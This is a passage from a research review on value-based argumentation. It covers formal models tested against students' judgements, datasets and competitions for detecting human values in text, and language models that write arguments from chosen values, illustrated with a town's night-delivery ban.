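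The study compared Bench-Capon's model with two simpler ones. Dung's model ignores values and treats every student-reported defeat as an attack. The values-only model ignores attacks and predicts that people accept the arguments whose values they prefer.

| Experiment | Students | Value-based argumentation | Dung's model | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insulin, values compared directly | 64 | 69.6% | 66.4% | 71.9% |
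| 2. Insulin, values rated from 1 to 10 | 62 | 69.4% | 68.5% | 62.9% |
| 3. Illegal evidence | 56 | 49.1% | 44.6% | 59.8% |

The percentages show how often each model predicted correctly. The differences in the first experiment are within the margin of error. In the second, Bench-Capon's model did better than values alone but barely better than Dung's, and the researchers could test it only on the 45 students who linked each argument to at most one value.

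The third experiment is the most revealing because it used just two arguments. Argument A was that X should go to prison because the evidence shows his guilt, and argument B was that the evidence is illegal, so a court can't use it to convict him. Most students (70%) agreed that B attacks A, and only 18% thought that A attacks B. Since nothing attacks B, every audience should accept it. But 45% accepted only A, 27% accepted only B and 14% accepted both. (The paper gives B's acceptance as 27%, which leaves out the students who accepted both.)

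The researchers' rival hypothesis was that people who rank the attacked argument's value higher reject the attacker instead of accepting both arguments. They tested it on the 27 students who linked A to evidence and B to legality, and who considered evidence at least as important as legality. Bench-Capon's model correctly predicted 22% of their responses, and the rival hypothesis 85%. The 85% is too high, because the researchers counted any student who accepted at most one argument as a success. That included nine students who considered the values equally important and chose A, although both hypotheses predict B for them. Under a strict count, the rival hypothesis was right for 13 of the 27 students (48%), still more than twice the model's rate.

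In the fourth experiment, 74 students judged two trials with the same structure, one in which the illegal evidence would convict X and one in which it would clear him. The model again predicted that everybody would accept the objection to the illegal evidence, but about two thirds of those who ranked evidence above legality did not accept it. Fifteen students also changed how they ranked the two values between the trials, so a person's ranking may be less stable than the model assumes.

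The researchers argue that none of this undermines the model as a standard of good reasoning, since people often reason badly. That defence works less well for the third experiment. Someone who would convict X because evidence matters more than procedure can't sensibly also accept that the court may not use that evidence. Bench-Capon's model allows both because a failed attack no longer counts as a conflict. This rule is harmless in the tax dispute, where a person can agree that enterprise deserves a reward and still vote for equality, but it produces a contradiction in the trial. The researchers sensibly suggest reversing the failed attack so that A defeats B.

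### Who decides which value an argument promotes?

The insulin experiments also exposed a problem with the model's inputs. One argument was that Martina, who takes Hal's place in the students' version, may use the insulin if she replaces it afterwards. Bench-Capon links this argument to property, but only one of the 64 students in the first experiment linked it to property alone, while 38% chose life and 31% chose both.

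In Bench-Capon's model, whoever builds the framework assigns each argument a single value. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) keeps this restriction even when it represents experts who rank the values differently. Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, object that the link between an argument and its value is "opaque", because the value is attached to the argument as a whole and nothing in the premises explains why the argument has that value.

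Allowing several values per argument doesn't solve this. The Argentine researchers tried a version in which an attack fails if the attacked argument has a value that the audience prefers to all of the attacker's. In another version, they multiplied how far an argument promotes each value by that value's importance and added the results. Both versions still needed someone to assign the values, and both predicted correctly 67.7% of the time in the second experiment, slightly less often than the original.

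A more promising approach is to include in the argument the reason an action promotes a value. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) describes a template for arguments about what to do: in the current circumstances, an action will bring about new circumstances, which achieve a goal and promote a value. The nurse could argue that vans are loud at night, so a ban would make the streets quiet, let residents sleep and promote health. An opponent can now challenge a particular step, for example by denying that the vans are loud or by pointing out a side effect.

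In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek (2024) apply values before any agent makes an argument. ASPIC+ is a framework for building arguments from premises and rules, in which an opponent can attack a premise, a conclusion or the use of a rule. In their version, each agent sets a minimum for each value, rates statements on each value, and argues only from statements that meet all its minimums. In one example, agent α requires at least 2 on one value and 1 on another. It rates a statement 3 and 2, so it can use the statement. Agent β requires 1 and 3 but rates the same statement 2 and 2, so it must reject the statement because the second rating is too low. An agent also drops any defeasible rule that involves a rejected statement.

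People can reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. Suppose one councillor opposes night deliveries because of noise and another because of exhaust fumes, and each rejects the other's premise. Both support a ban. Wallner and colleagues define a group's collectively accepted arguments as those that every member accepts, which here leaves only the ban. They point out that such a set may be unable to defend itself against counterarguments. If a baker argues for night deliveries, each councillor has a reply, but there is none that both accept.

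When an agent rejects an ordinary premise under this method, the program adds the premise's negation to the agent's beliefs. A councillor who cares about livelihood might therefore deny that vans wake anyone. This represents motivated reasoning fairly well, as Zurek and Wyner intended, but it is a poor way for a council to make decisions. A designer can prevent it by entering established facts as axioms, which values don't filter. The method also needs more stipulation than Bench-Capon's, because somebody has to supply a rating for each combination of agent, value and statement. But the ratings show which premise a value affects.

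### CAVA and the garden sprinkler

In *CAVA* (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment), McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) instead trace each argument from something measurable up to a value, using an automatic garden sprinkler as their example.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Abstract factors in a decision | Functioning (keeping the garden watered) and conservation (not wasting water) |
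| Features | Things the agent can measure | Whether the garden is watered, and whether the sprinkler uses water |
| Options | The agent's choices | Turn the sprinkler on or leave it off |
| Influences | Links from features to values, and from values to more abstract ones | The garden's state affects functioning, and water use affects conservation |
| Perspectives | Orderings from the point of view of a value | Watered is better than not watered, and no water use is better than some |
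| Contexts | Conditions that change the other parts | Normal weather or rain |

All influences lead to a root value, which can represent one ultimate value, such as utility, or just mark the point where the model stops comparing. In the example, functioning ranks above conservation from the root's perspective. An outcome function then gives the result of each option for each feature. The second entry in the printed version mistakenly gives "not watered" as the water use when the sprinkler is turned on. The correct entry is that the garden is not watered if the sprinkler stays off.

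An argument consists of an option, a feature and the path from that feature to the root. Two options and two features give four arguments:

- A1: Turn it on, considering whether the garden is watered.
- A2: Leave it off, considering whether the garden is watered.
- A3: Turn it on, considering water use.
- A4: Leave it off, considering water use.

In normal weather, A1 defeats A2 because a watered garden is better, and A4 defeats A3 because using no water is better. A1 also defeats A4, since functioning ranks above conservation. Only A1 survives, so the sprinkler turns on.

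Rain activates a second context, in which the garden gets watered whichever option the agent chooses and functioning no longer has priority. A1, A2 and A4 are acceptable, and A4 still defeats A3. Turning the sprinkler on is credulously acceptable, meaning that at least one acceptable argument supports it. Leaving it off is sceptically acceptable because it does as well as turning it on for every value cited in an acceptable argument, so the sprinkler should stay off.

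The rain context needs both changes. If functioning kept its priority, A1 would still defeat A4 even though turning the sprinkler on no longer helps the garden. The two options would then tie, and the sprinkler could waste water in the rain. A person would see that functioning is no longer at stake and choose based on conservation. CAVA's ranking applies whether or not the values conflict, so the designer has to foresee the problem and remove the ranking.

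CAVA also allows values that people can't compare, because its perspectives are partial orders. Suppose the root had no ranking on a dry day. A1 would support turning the sprinkler on, A4 would support leaving it off, and neither would defeat the other. Both options would be credulously acceptable, but neither would be sceptically acceptable. The program would output a reason for each and leave the choice open, much as the Pareto front did for the Barcelona doctors.

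In CAVA, a context can add or remove values, features and links, whereas in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy it can change only importance. If two contexts conflict, the one with more specific conditions overrides the other. If neither is more specific, the program can't combine them, so a drought context that contradicts the rain context could leave the sprinkler without a usable model.

The designer still chooses the features and influences, but each argument shows its full path, so a critic can dispute a particular link. This is an improvement on attaching a label to a whole argument. So far, McKinlay and colleagues have worked out the approach on paper for a single agent, leaving a software implementation to future work.

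### How much agreement is enough?

Groups often have to act while their members still accept different arguments. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) is named after a management practice in which people commit to a decision without full consensus. The paper measures how close a group is to agreement when its members share the same arguments and the same attacks between them but rank values differently.

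The group first chooses a topic, the set of arguments it wants to settle. A member's satisfaction with a proposed outcome is the proportion of topic arguments that have the same status, accepted or rejected, in the outcome and in the member's own view. In one example, the topic consists of four arguments, each with its own value. Arguments a and b attack each other, c attacks b, and d attacks c.

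| Agent | Value preference | Accepts | Satisfaction with {a, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a's value over b's | a, d | 1 |
| 1 | b's value over a's | b, d | 1/2 |
| 2 | c's value over d's | a, c, d | 3/4 |

The degree of minimal agreement is the least satisfied agent's satisfaction under the outcome that makes it highest. Here it is 1/2. The degrees of mean and median agreement, which use the average satisfaction and the middle agent's satisfaction instead, are both 3/4.

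With three agents and four arguments, some outcome always matches every agent on at least two arguments, so minimal agreement cannot fall below 1/2. Minimal agreement also counts all topic arguments equally. If a were the argument for passing the night ban and the topic contained nothing else, agent 1 would disagree completely with the other two and minimal agreement would be 0. The outcome does not have to be defensible, because it can be any combination of topic arguments, including arguments that attack each other.

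Used with care, the measures can help a group decide whether to keep debating or commit, and identify the value that divides its members. If the agents in the example ignored every preference involving b's value, minimal agreement would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, which makes b's value a good subject for further discussion.

A group also needs to know whether an agreement will last. Kampik and Nieves prove that, under certain rules for accepting arguments, complete agreement on a topic holds when new arguments are added, as long as none of them attacks an argument that the agents accept. They studied partial agreement by simulating three agents with random preferences who received up to 15 new arguments. Median agreement changed least and minimal agreement changed most, especially when new arguments also joined the topic. Random arguments are a weak guide to a real council, but the pattern suggests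 a risk in committing once most members are satisfied, because the decision may keep its majority while one member's satisfaction falls sharply.

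## How are values found in what people write?

Value-based argumentation works only if someone has first identified the values each argument promotes. A clerk could do this for the four comments on the night ban, but the town would need software for four thousand. Language researchers train such software on arguments that people have labelled by hand.

### Labelling an argument

The task usually starts from an argument in three parts: a conclusion, a stance for or against it, and a premise that gives the reason. The program must identify the values the premise draws on. For example, one argument opposes ending economic sanctions on the premise that sanctions provide security and ensure fair treatment of citizens. Its labels are "security: societal" and "universalism: concern", a category that includes justice and equality.

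In 2022 Johannes Kiesel and colleagues published the scheme behind these labels, along with Webis-ArgValues-22, a set of 5,270 labelled arguments. The scheme groups 54 specific values, such as "be just" and "have privacy", into 20 categories. Nineteen categories come from Schwartz's refined list, and the twentieth, "universalism: objectivity", covers appeals to logic and an objective view. A web page for a later competition, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023*, describes the arguments that count towards each value. "Be compliant", for instance, covers arguments for following laws or rules.

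In the town, the nurse's argument would have the conclusion "We should ban night deliveries", the stance "for" and the premise that residents need sleep. An annotator would probably choose "have good health" and perhaps "have a comfortable life", both of which belong to "security: personal". The argument about small shops and the supermarket would get the label "be just".

Almost all the original arguments came from the United States. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) expanded the set to 9,324 arguments and raised the share of non-US arguments from 5% to 20%.

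| Source | Kind of text | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs | Arguments that crowdworkers wrote to order on 71 topics | 7,368 |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | Comments on citizens' proposals | 1,098 |
| Group Discussion Ideas | Pros and cons of topics in Indian news | 399 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | Islamic sermons, letters and sayings | 279 |
| Zhihu | Answers on a Chinese question site | 100 |
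| The New York Times | Editorials about the pandemic | 80 |

Three crowdworkers read each new argument and answered a yes/no question for each of the 54 values, for a total of 774,360 answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Social scientists commonly ask for at least 0.67 even to draw tentative conclusions. A program merged the three sets of answers into one, and an expert reviewed 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers disagreed.

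In the finished data, 94% of arguments are labelled with at least two values and only 18 arguments with none. Bench-Capon's model gives every argument exactly one value, so using it here would mean discarding some of the labels on most of these arguments.

### The 2023 competition

Researchers usually score the programs by F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the proportion of the program's labels that are correct, and recall is the proportion of the correct labels that it finds:

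F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because most values are absent from most arguments. BERT, an older language model that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues trained on the data, made the right yes/no decision 88% of the time but found only a third of the correct labels, for an F1 of 0.42. A program that assigns every category to every argument has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.15, so its F1 is 0.26.

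Thirty-nine teams entered ValueEval, a 2023 competition using this data. The organisers, Kiesel and colleagues, reported that the best F1 score was 0.87 for "universalism: nature" and above 0.70 for only three of the other 19 categories. The best score across all 20 categories was 0.56, from an ensemble of twelve neural networks.

Arguments about nature are probably easy to recognise because they use words like "forest" and "emissions". Other values are hard to recognise because they are rare. Annotators found "be just" in 24% of the arguments but "be neat and tidy" in only 0.3%, or about 28 arguments, too few for a program to learn much from. Values can also be implicit. One commenter on Europe's migration policy wrote that discussing the past is useless because all the slaves and their owners are dead, and that nobody can blame the grandchildren. The annotators labelled this "be just",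 although the comment doesn't mention justice.

### Single sentences, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 competition used ordinary prose instead of prepared arguments. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes the data as 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, which the organisers also translated into English. The texts contain 74,231 sentences, about half of which express no value. Competing programs had to identify which of Schwartz's 19 refined values each sentence expresses. Scores were much lower than in 2023, but the two competitions are not comparable because the texts and labels differ.

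| Approach | F1, averaged over 19 values |
|---|---|
| Best 2024 entry, original languages | 0.39 |
| Ensemble with a tuned threshold for each value (2026) | 0.34 |
| One model given the whole document and definitions of values (2026) | 0.31 |
| Best 2024 entries, English translation | 0.28 |
| Best large language model without training examples (2026) | 0.24 |

The easiest way to improve results was to lower the threshold, the probability above which a program assigns a label. Lowering it from the default of 0.5 raised a single model's F1 from 0.282 to 0.317, whereas combining several models added only 0.018.

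Surrounding text also helps a model that has been trained to use it. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, gave a trained model either a single sentence or the document around it, with or without two short notes on the meaning of particular values. The document raised F1 from 0.260 to 0.285, and adding the notes raised it to 0.314. In one article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. Given only that sentence, the model labeled it "benevolence: caring". Given the document and notes on societal security, it produced the correct label, "security: societal". But the notes also led it to apply that label wrongly to another sentence in the article. Randomly picked notes worked almost as well for this model (0.311), so having definitions in training seems to have helped more than having the right ones.

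Large language models without task-specific training did worse, and giving them the whole document didn't reliably help. These models had 12 to 123 billion parameters and dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Results also depend on the measure used. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) found that leading language models matched the best annotators at recognising moral foundations, with fewer missed labels and slightly more false alarms. It used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on texts with a value and on texts without it. When a value is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly reduce precision, and therefore F1, while hardly affecting balanced accuracy.

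Two studies tested whether Schwartz's circle, which describes which values go together, can help programs detect values. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) had programs choose a broad region of the circle before choosing a value within it. This didn't reliably improve the results, because a mistake in the first step rules out the correct value in the second. In *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), Yeste and Rosso instead adjusted a program's final choice, giving a small bonus to neighbouring values and a small penalty to opposite ones. The adjustment changed the choice for about 2.5% of sentences and left F1 unchanged. The chosen values fitted the circle slightly better, but not when the researchers shuffled the order of the values. The penalty has to stay small because people often write about conflicts between opposite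 values, such as the baker's success and the neighbours' welfare.

Systems still detect rare values poorly. Humility appears in 0.24% of the sentences, and no system in the study of context and model size reached an F1 of 0.18 for it. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Annotators agreed only moderately (0.486), and the curators then kept only the dominant values in each sentence, so a system loses points for finding a genuine secondary value.

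### Deriving values from the setting

All these programs look for values on a fixed list. Axies, a method that Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues describe in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, has people derive a list from comments on a particular subject, with language software choosing what they read. The researchers used the comments on energy policy from Súdwest-Fryslân and a much larger Dutch consultation on lifting COVID-19 restrictions, with 59,461 comments. The method has four steps:

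1. Software converts every comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings are close together.
2. Each annotator works alone. The software shows the comment that is farthest from everything the group has seen and from the values this annotator has already listed. The annotator adds a value with keywords, revises an existing one or moves on, and stops when new comments no longer change the list.
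3. The annotators combine their lists. The software presents the two most similar values, and the group merges them, rewords them or leaves them alone, then goes on to the next pair.
4. The group writes a defining goal for each value. For "economic prosperity", it is being able to pay for what you need.

Two groups of three researchers did this for both subjects. Reading took each person a little over an hour per subject, and combining the lists took about two hours. The energy lists include landscape preservation, energy independence and regional benefits, which a council could act on more directly than "security" or "universalism".

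Another 74 people compared the derived values with Schwartz's ten. Two graduate students with a background in policy, who weren't told which list each value came from, rated how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about it. The derived values scored significantly higher for the subject they came from, and their advantage was larger for energy than for COVID-19. Then 72 crowdworkers used the lists to label comments. They applied the derived values more often and agreed more about them, although agreement was still low.

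The energy lists were longer than Schwartz's, which might explain some of the extra labels, but the COVID-19 lists were about as long as his and showed the same gain. The crowdworkers found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's. The least clear was "distrust", which stood for the view that governments and large companies shouldn't solve problems on citizens' behalf.

It is less certain that another group would produce the same list. Liscio and colleagues note that every value in one group's list had a counterpart in the other's, but they counted any two values as related if annotators had applied both to at least one comment. They also did not compare Axies with a version in which people read comments in random order, so the software's contribution is unknown.

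For the night ban, Axies might produce "undisturbed sleep" and "survival of small shops", which Schwartz's list leaves out. But the town couldn't then compare its residents with those of a city that had derived a different list, which is the main reason to keep a general list.

### Does a label mean the same everywhere?

Even with a fixed list, a comparison between communities is fair only if each label means the same thing in all of them. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues took programs trained on the three largest sources and tested them on texts from the other three. The table shows F1 for the 20 categories.

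| Test texts | Every label assigned | 2023 winner | Llama-2-7B, trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Zhihu | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| The New York Times | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Part of the drop comes from how often the labels occur rather than from meaning. An average category applies to about 15% of arguments from the training sources but only 7% of those from the Nahj al-Balagha and 8% from the newspaper. When a label is rarer, a larger share of a program's uses of it are false alarms. A crude estimate, using averages over categories, is that the 2023 winner's F1 would have fallen to roughly 0.41 on the religious texts and 0.44 on the editorials even if it had made errors at the same rates everywhere. The real scores are lower, particularly for the editorials. Culture is unlikely to explain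 the extra drop on the editorials, since most of the training arguments were American too. The style of editorials, or the small sample of 80 arguments, seems a better explanation.

Western annotators labelled all the sources, so this test can't show whether people in different communities would understand a label the same way. A reader who knew the Nahj al-Balagha well might have found other values in it.

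The 2024 data has the opposite problem. A separate team labelled each language, and the teams found values in 30% of the French and English sentences but 86% of the Hebrew ones. It's hard to believe that Hebrew news and manifestos contain nearly three times as many appeals to values. The teams probably applied the labels differently, but several teams would have to label the same texts to separate that effect from real differences between the texts.

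Errors also distort comparisons when a label does mean the same to everyone. Yeste and Rosso give an example in which a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. Suppose a program finds half of the sentences that express the value and wrongly labels 5% of the rest. It will report 11.3% for manifestos and 7.7% for news, so a real difference of 8 points becomes 3.6. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the general rule is:

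measured difference = (recall − rate of false alarms) × real difference

In their data, differences between languages shrank by about 40% even when the thresholds were set to give the right total number of labels. The usual practice of choosing thresholds for the best F1 produced 28% too many labels, while the default threshold produced 39% too few. One language model, Gemma-2-9B, found the value of stimulation more often in news than in manifestos, the reverse of the expert labels.

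The best remedy was to label some documents from each group by hand and use them to correct that group's estimate. This detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, while simple counts detected 49%. For such differences, about 20 labelled documents per group were enough to improve on simple counts. So if the town wants to compare what shopkeepers and residents care about, it should label a sample of comments from both groups by hand before relying on the software.

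### What a label is evidence of

A value label describes a piece of text, and the writer may not hold the value. For example, a supermarket that wants the night ban could appeal to residents' sleep even if it didn't care about it. The gap is especially clear in the 2023 data, where 79% of the arguments come from a collection in which crowdworkers had to write one argument for and one against the same proposal. Yeste and Rosso also warn against treating their labels as evidence that a person holds a value.

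Labels can also fail to show whether a text presents a value as fulfilled or as held back. Annotators of the 2024 data recorded this distinction, but the official scoring merges the two categories. A sentence about a thriving reef and one about noise that harms marine animals would both count as "universalism: nature".

Readers also differ in which values they see in a text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*, had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 posts expressed each of the 19 values. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" agreed that it expressed concern for others and not tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The correlation between two people's rankings of the values in a post averaged only 0.20, although all the raters had completed training. This figure exaggerates the disagreement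 somewhat. If two people each see a single value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how much raters cared about a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues then built a model that predicts an individual's ratings from the post and that person's answers to 25 calibration questions. Its predictions correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings, compared with 0.26 for the average rating of the other people who saw the post. The calibration questions wouldn't have helped if the disagreement had been random error.

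*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) supports the more traditional view that disagreement is partly error, because removing the noisiest annotations improved its classifiers. Both findings can be true, since some annotators are careless and some careful annotators read the same sentence differently. Discarding unusual labels removes both the mistakes and the real differences in reading, which is acceptable if the town only wants to sort comments by category. If the council wants to know whether the baker will recognise its defence of the ban as an appeal to fairness, the majority's label could mislead it.

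## Can a language model argue from chosen values?

The council might want to defend the night ban to the baker by appealing to something he values, such as the survival of small shops. A program can produce such an argument by selecting existing sentences that express the chosen values, by training on arguments that people have labelled with values, or by following an instruction to argue from those values. All three methods rely on value labels, if only to check the result.

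### Selecting sentences that carry a value

Project Debater, an IBM system, builds speeches from sentences in an archive of 400 million news articles. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Debater*, added a filter based on the five moral foundations. The user supplies a topic, a stance and the foundations to argue from, and the system takes four steps:

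1. It runs four searches for sentences on the topic, some of them aimed at claims and one at evidence.
2. A classifier labels each sentence with the foundations it expresses. The system drops sentences that express no foundation and those that express one the user didn't ask for.
3. It keeps sentences that probably contain a claim or evidence and that support the chosen stance.
4. It groups these by theme, removes repetition and turns each theme into a paragraph.

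When asked to oppose globalisation on grounds of loyalty, authority and purity, the system wrote about the loss of old traditions. It wrote about gender inequality and harm to indigenous peoples when asked to argue from care and fairness.

The classifier is the weak part. A program labelled the classifier's 230,000 training texts, and when two of the researchers checked 100 of these, both accepted the labels on only 44. On hand-labelled arguments, the classifier's F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.28 for an earlier model.

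For the experiment, the system wrote 60 arguments, covering ten topics, two stances and three framings. One framing used care and fairness, which liberals tend to stress. Another used loyalty, authority and purity, which conservatives weigh more heavily than liberals do. The third had no moral filter. Three liberals and three conservatives then ranked the three framings of each argument by effectiveness, so the best possible mean rank is 1 and the worst is 3. The last column shows what two of the researchers found when they marked the moral passages in the arguments.

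| Framing | Mean rank, liberals | Mean rank, conservatives | Moral passages about loyalty, authority or purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | 1.80 | 1.63 | 47% |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | 2.17 | 2.23 | 66% |
| No moral filter | 2.03 | 2.13 | 68% |

Both groups preferred care and fairness. Across all six readers, the mean rank was 1.72, compared with 2.08 without a filter. Alshomary and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but they call the results preliminary. The 120 rankings came from only six people, so they are much weaker evidence than rankings from 120 people would be.

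They also suggest that conservatives were more susceptible to moral framing, because conservatives put one of the two morally framed arguments first 75% of the time, compared with 63% for liberals. Random choice would give 67%, so neither figure means much.

A more serious problem, visible in the last column, is that the filter for loyalty, authority and purity barely changed the share of such passages, because the unfiltered arguments were already full of appeals to authority. The experiment therefore can't show whether conservatives prefer arguments from their own foundations. Still, a system can shift an argument towards care and fairness by selecting its material, and six readers liked the result.

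### Training on labelled arguments

A system that selects sentences can only use what people have already written. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, instead trained a language model to write like someone with a given value system, a method they call value injection. A profile defines the target value system by scoring each of Schwartz's ten values from 1 (not important) to 6 (very important). They trained the model on the value-labelled arguments from the 2023 competition.

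To decide whether a person with that profile would make an argument, the program takes the person's lowest score among the values the argument expresses. If that score is at least 3, the model learns to answer with "I would say" followed by the argument. Otherwise it learns to answer with "I would not say". Kang and colleagues reason that people are unlikely to make an argument if they care little about one of the values in it.

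One of their profiles scores tradition highest, at 4.2, and benevolence and self-direction lowest, at 2.1 each. One training argument supports gender-neutral language because it avoids offending people with stereotypes. Its labels are conformity and universalism, which this person scores at 2.9 and 2.7. The lower of the two scores is 2.7, so the model learns that this person would not make this argument. Another argument opposes school uniforms because many parents can't afford them. Its only label is security, which the person scores at 3.1, so the model learns that the person would make this argument.

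The rule has two weaknesses. First, it would stop somebody who scores universalism at 6 and conformity at 2 from arguing for gender-neutral language on grounds of equality, though they might gladly do so. Second, it ignores the argument's stance. If another argument defended school uniforms because they make pupils safer, and its only label was security, the model would learn that the same person would make that argument too. The profile would then determine which reasons the model gives but not which side it takes.

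In a second exercise, the model rates how well an argument describes it on a six-point scale, and learns to answer with the person's score for a value in the argument. Kang and colleagues trained models for 128 profiles they derived from a survey of 54,763 people in 28 European countries. They compared these with models that only received the profile in their instructions. The table shows the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

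| Model | Value questionnaire | Opinions on public issues |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, instructed | 0.189 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, instructed | 0.146 | 0.169 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained on arguments only | 0.182 | 0.174 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained on the six-point scale only | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained on both | 0.034 | 0.099 |

On the questionnaire, an error of 0.034 means missing the target by roughly 0.9 points on the six-point scale, and an error of 0.189 means missing it by roughly 2.2. Almost all the improvement came from the six-point exercise. Training on arguments alone barely helped with the questionnaire and made the predicted opinions worse. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the argument exercise having only two possible answers, but the weaknesses of the rule probably contributed.

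They also had graduate students compare arguments by the trained models with arguments by the instructed LLaMA and choose the one that better fitted the profile. The model trained on both exercises won most often. One of its arguments, written for the profile above, was that assisted suicide should be a criminal offence because taking another person's life is against the law. The researchers count this as an appeal to tradition. But the labelling scheme assigns appeals to obeying the law to conformity, which this person scores at 2.9, so by the training rule they would not say it. (The argument is also circular.)

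### Instructing a general model

Training a separate model for every profile is expensive, and later models follow instructions much better than those of 2023. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, measured how well an instruction alone can steer a model toward a chosen value. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model 1,000 conversations to continue, first with a neutral instruction and then with one that asked for a response in line with a named value. They repeated this for each of Schwartz's ten values, and a classifier judged whether the value was present in the responses.

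Their score, which rewards a response for containing the value and penalises it for losing a value already in the conversation, rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Their counts are easier to interpret. Averaged over the ten values, the classifier found the requested value 55% of the time with the neutral instruction and 82% of the time when the instruction named it. Achievement reached 93%, but conformity rose only from 41% to 51%.

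The instruction clearly works, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The classifier's F1 was only 0.66, and it took the previous turn as input along with the response, so it could attribute a value to the model that the other speaker had expressed. The responses were also short replies in everyday conversation, which don't have to support a conclusion.

More recent systems add planning. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an agent that first writes a description of its audience, including their values and "emotional triggers". The agent then plans the argument and searches the web for evidence that suits each part's rhetorical goal.

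### What models do when nobody chooses the values

An instruction to argue from chosen values has to work against a model's defaults. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, studied these defaults by comparing human debates with machine-written ones. They took 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates, with one human debate for each. Four general models and R-Debater, a system built for debating, then wrote debates on the same topics with the same turn structure and roughly the same length. The researchers told them which side to take and to answer the opponent, but not which values to use.

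To analyze a debate, one program extracts each premise from a turn and pairs it with the speaker's overall claim. A second program scores the pair from 0 to 1 on each of Schwartz's ten values, then divides each score by the total of all ten to give a distribution that sums to 1. The distribution for a turn is the average over its premises, and the distributions for each side and for the whole debate are averages over their turns.

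Li and colleagues distinguish value expression, which concerns the range of values in a debate, from value organisation, which concerns how the debate arranges them. They measure expression mainly by counting the values that make up at least 5% of the debate's distribution. Their main measure of organisation is entropy, which is low when a distribution is concentrated on a few values and high when it is spread over many:

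H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

P(v) is the share of value v. Suppose the nurse gives one reason, and the program scores it 0.9 for security, 0.3 for benevolence and 0 for everything else. Dividing by 1.2 gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −0.75 × ln 0.75 − 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 0.56. The entropy would be ln 4 = 1.39 for a reason that drew equally on four values, and 0 for one that drew on a single value.

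Measuring entropy at several levels shows how a speaker arranges values. For example, two speakers might each take two turns in support of the night ban. The first spends one turn entirely on security and the other entirely on universalism, so each turn has an entropy of 0. The second mixes the two values equally in both turns, so each turn has an entropy of 0.69. Over both turns together, each speaker has used the two values equally and has an entropy of 0.69, so only the per-turn entropy distinguishes them.

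The study found a milder version of this contrast. Human turns had a mean entropy of 1.25, while the systems' turns ranged from 1.47 to 1.55. Over whole debates the gap shrank to between 0.06 and 0.11, and for GPT-5.4 it was no longer statistically significant. If the paper used natural logarithms, which it doesn't specify, a typical human turn was as concentrated as an even split over 3.5 values, and a typical system turn as an even split over 4.3 to 4.7. Humans also changed their mix of values more from one turn to the next.

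On whether love is necessary for humanity, for example, the human speakers kept returning to dignity and unconditional recognition. R-Debater brought in intimacy, social stability, personal growth, autonomy and the decline of arranged marriage.

The researchers then asked 120 current and former university debaters to judge the debates without knowing who had written them. The judges rated each debate's quality from 1 to 7. They also compared pairs of debates on the same topic and chose the one in each pair that better kept to a focused core of values.

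| Source | Values used (of ten) | Entropy per turn | Quality | Chosen as more focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.9 | 1.25 | 6.08 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 | 1.47 | 5.92 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.4 | 1.55 | 5.85 | 51% |
| R-Debater | 5.5 | 1.53 | 5.42 | 49% |
| Claude-3.6 Sonnet | 5.5 | 1.48 | 5.32 | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 5.6 | 1.52 | 4.63 | 27% |

Judges chose the human debate in 74% of the comparisons that included one. But they rated GPT-5.4 slightly above humans for how clearly it expressed values (6.01 against 5.77), so clarity and focus seem to be different qualities. Li and colleagues say this supports their distinction between expression and organisation.

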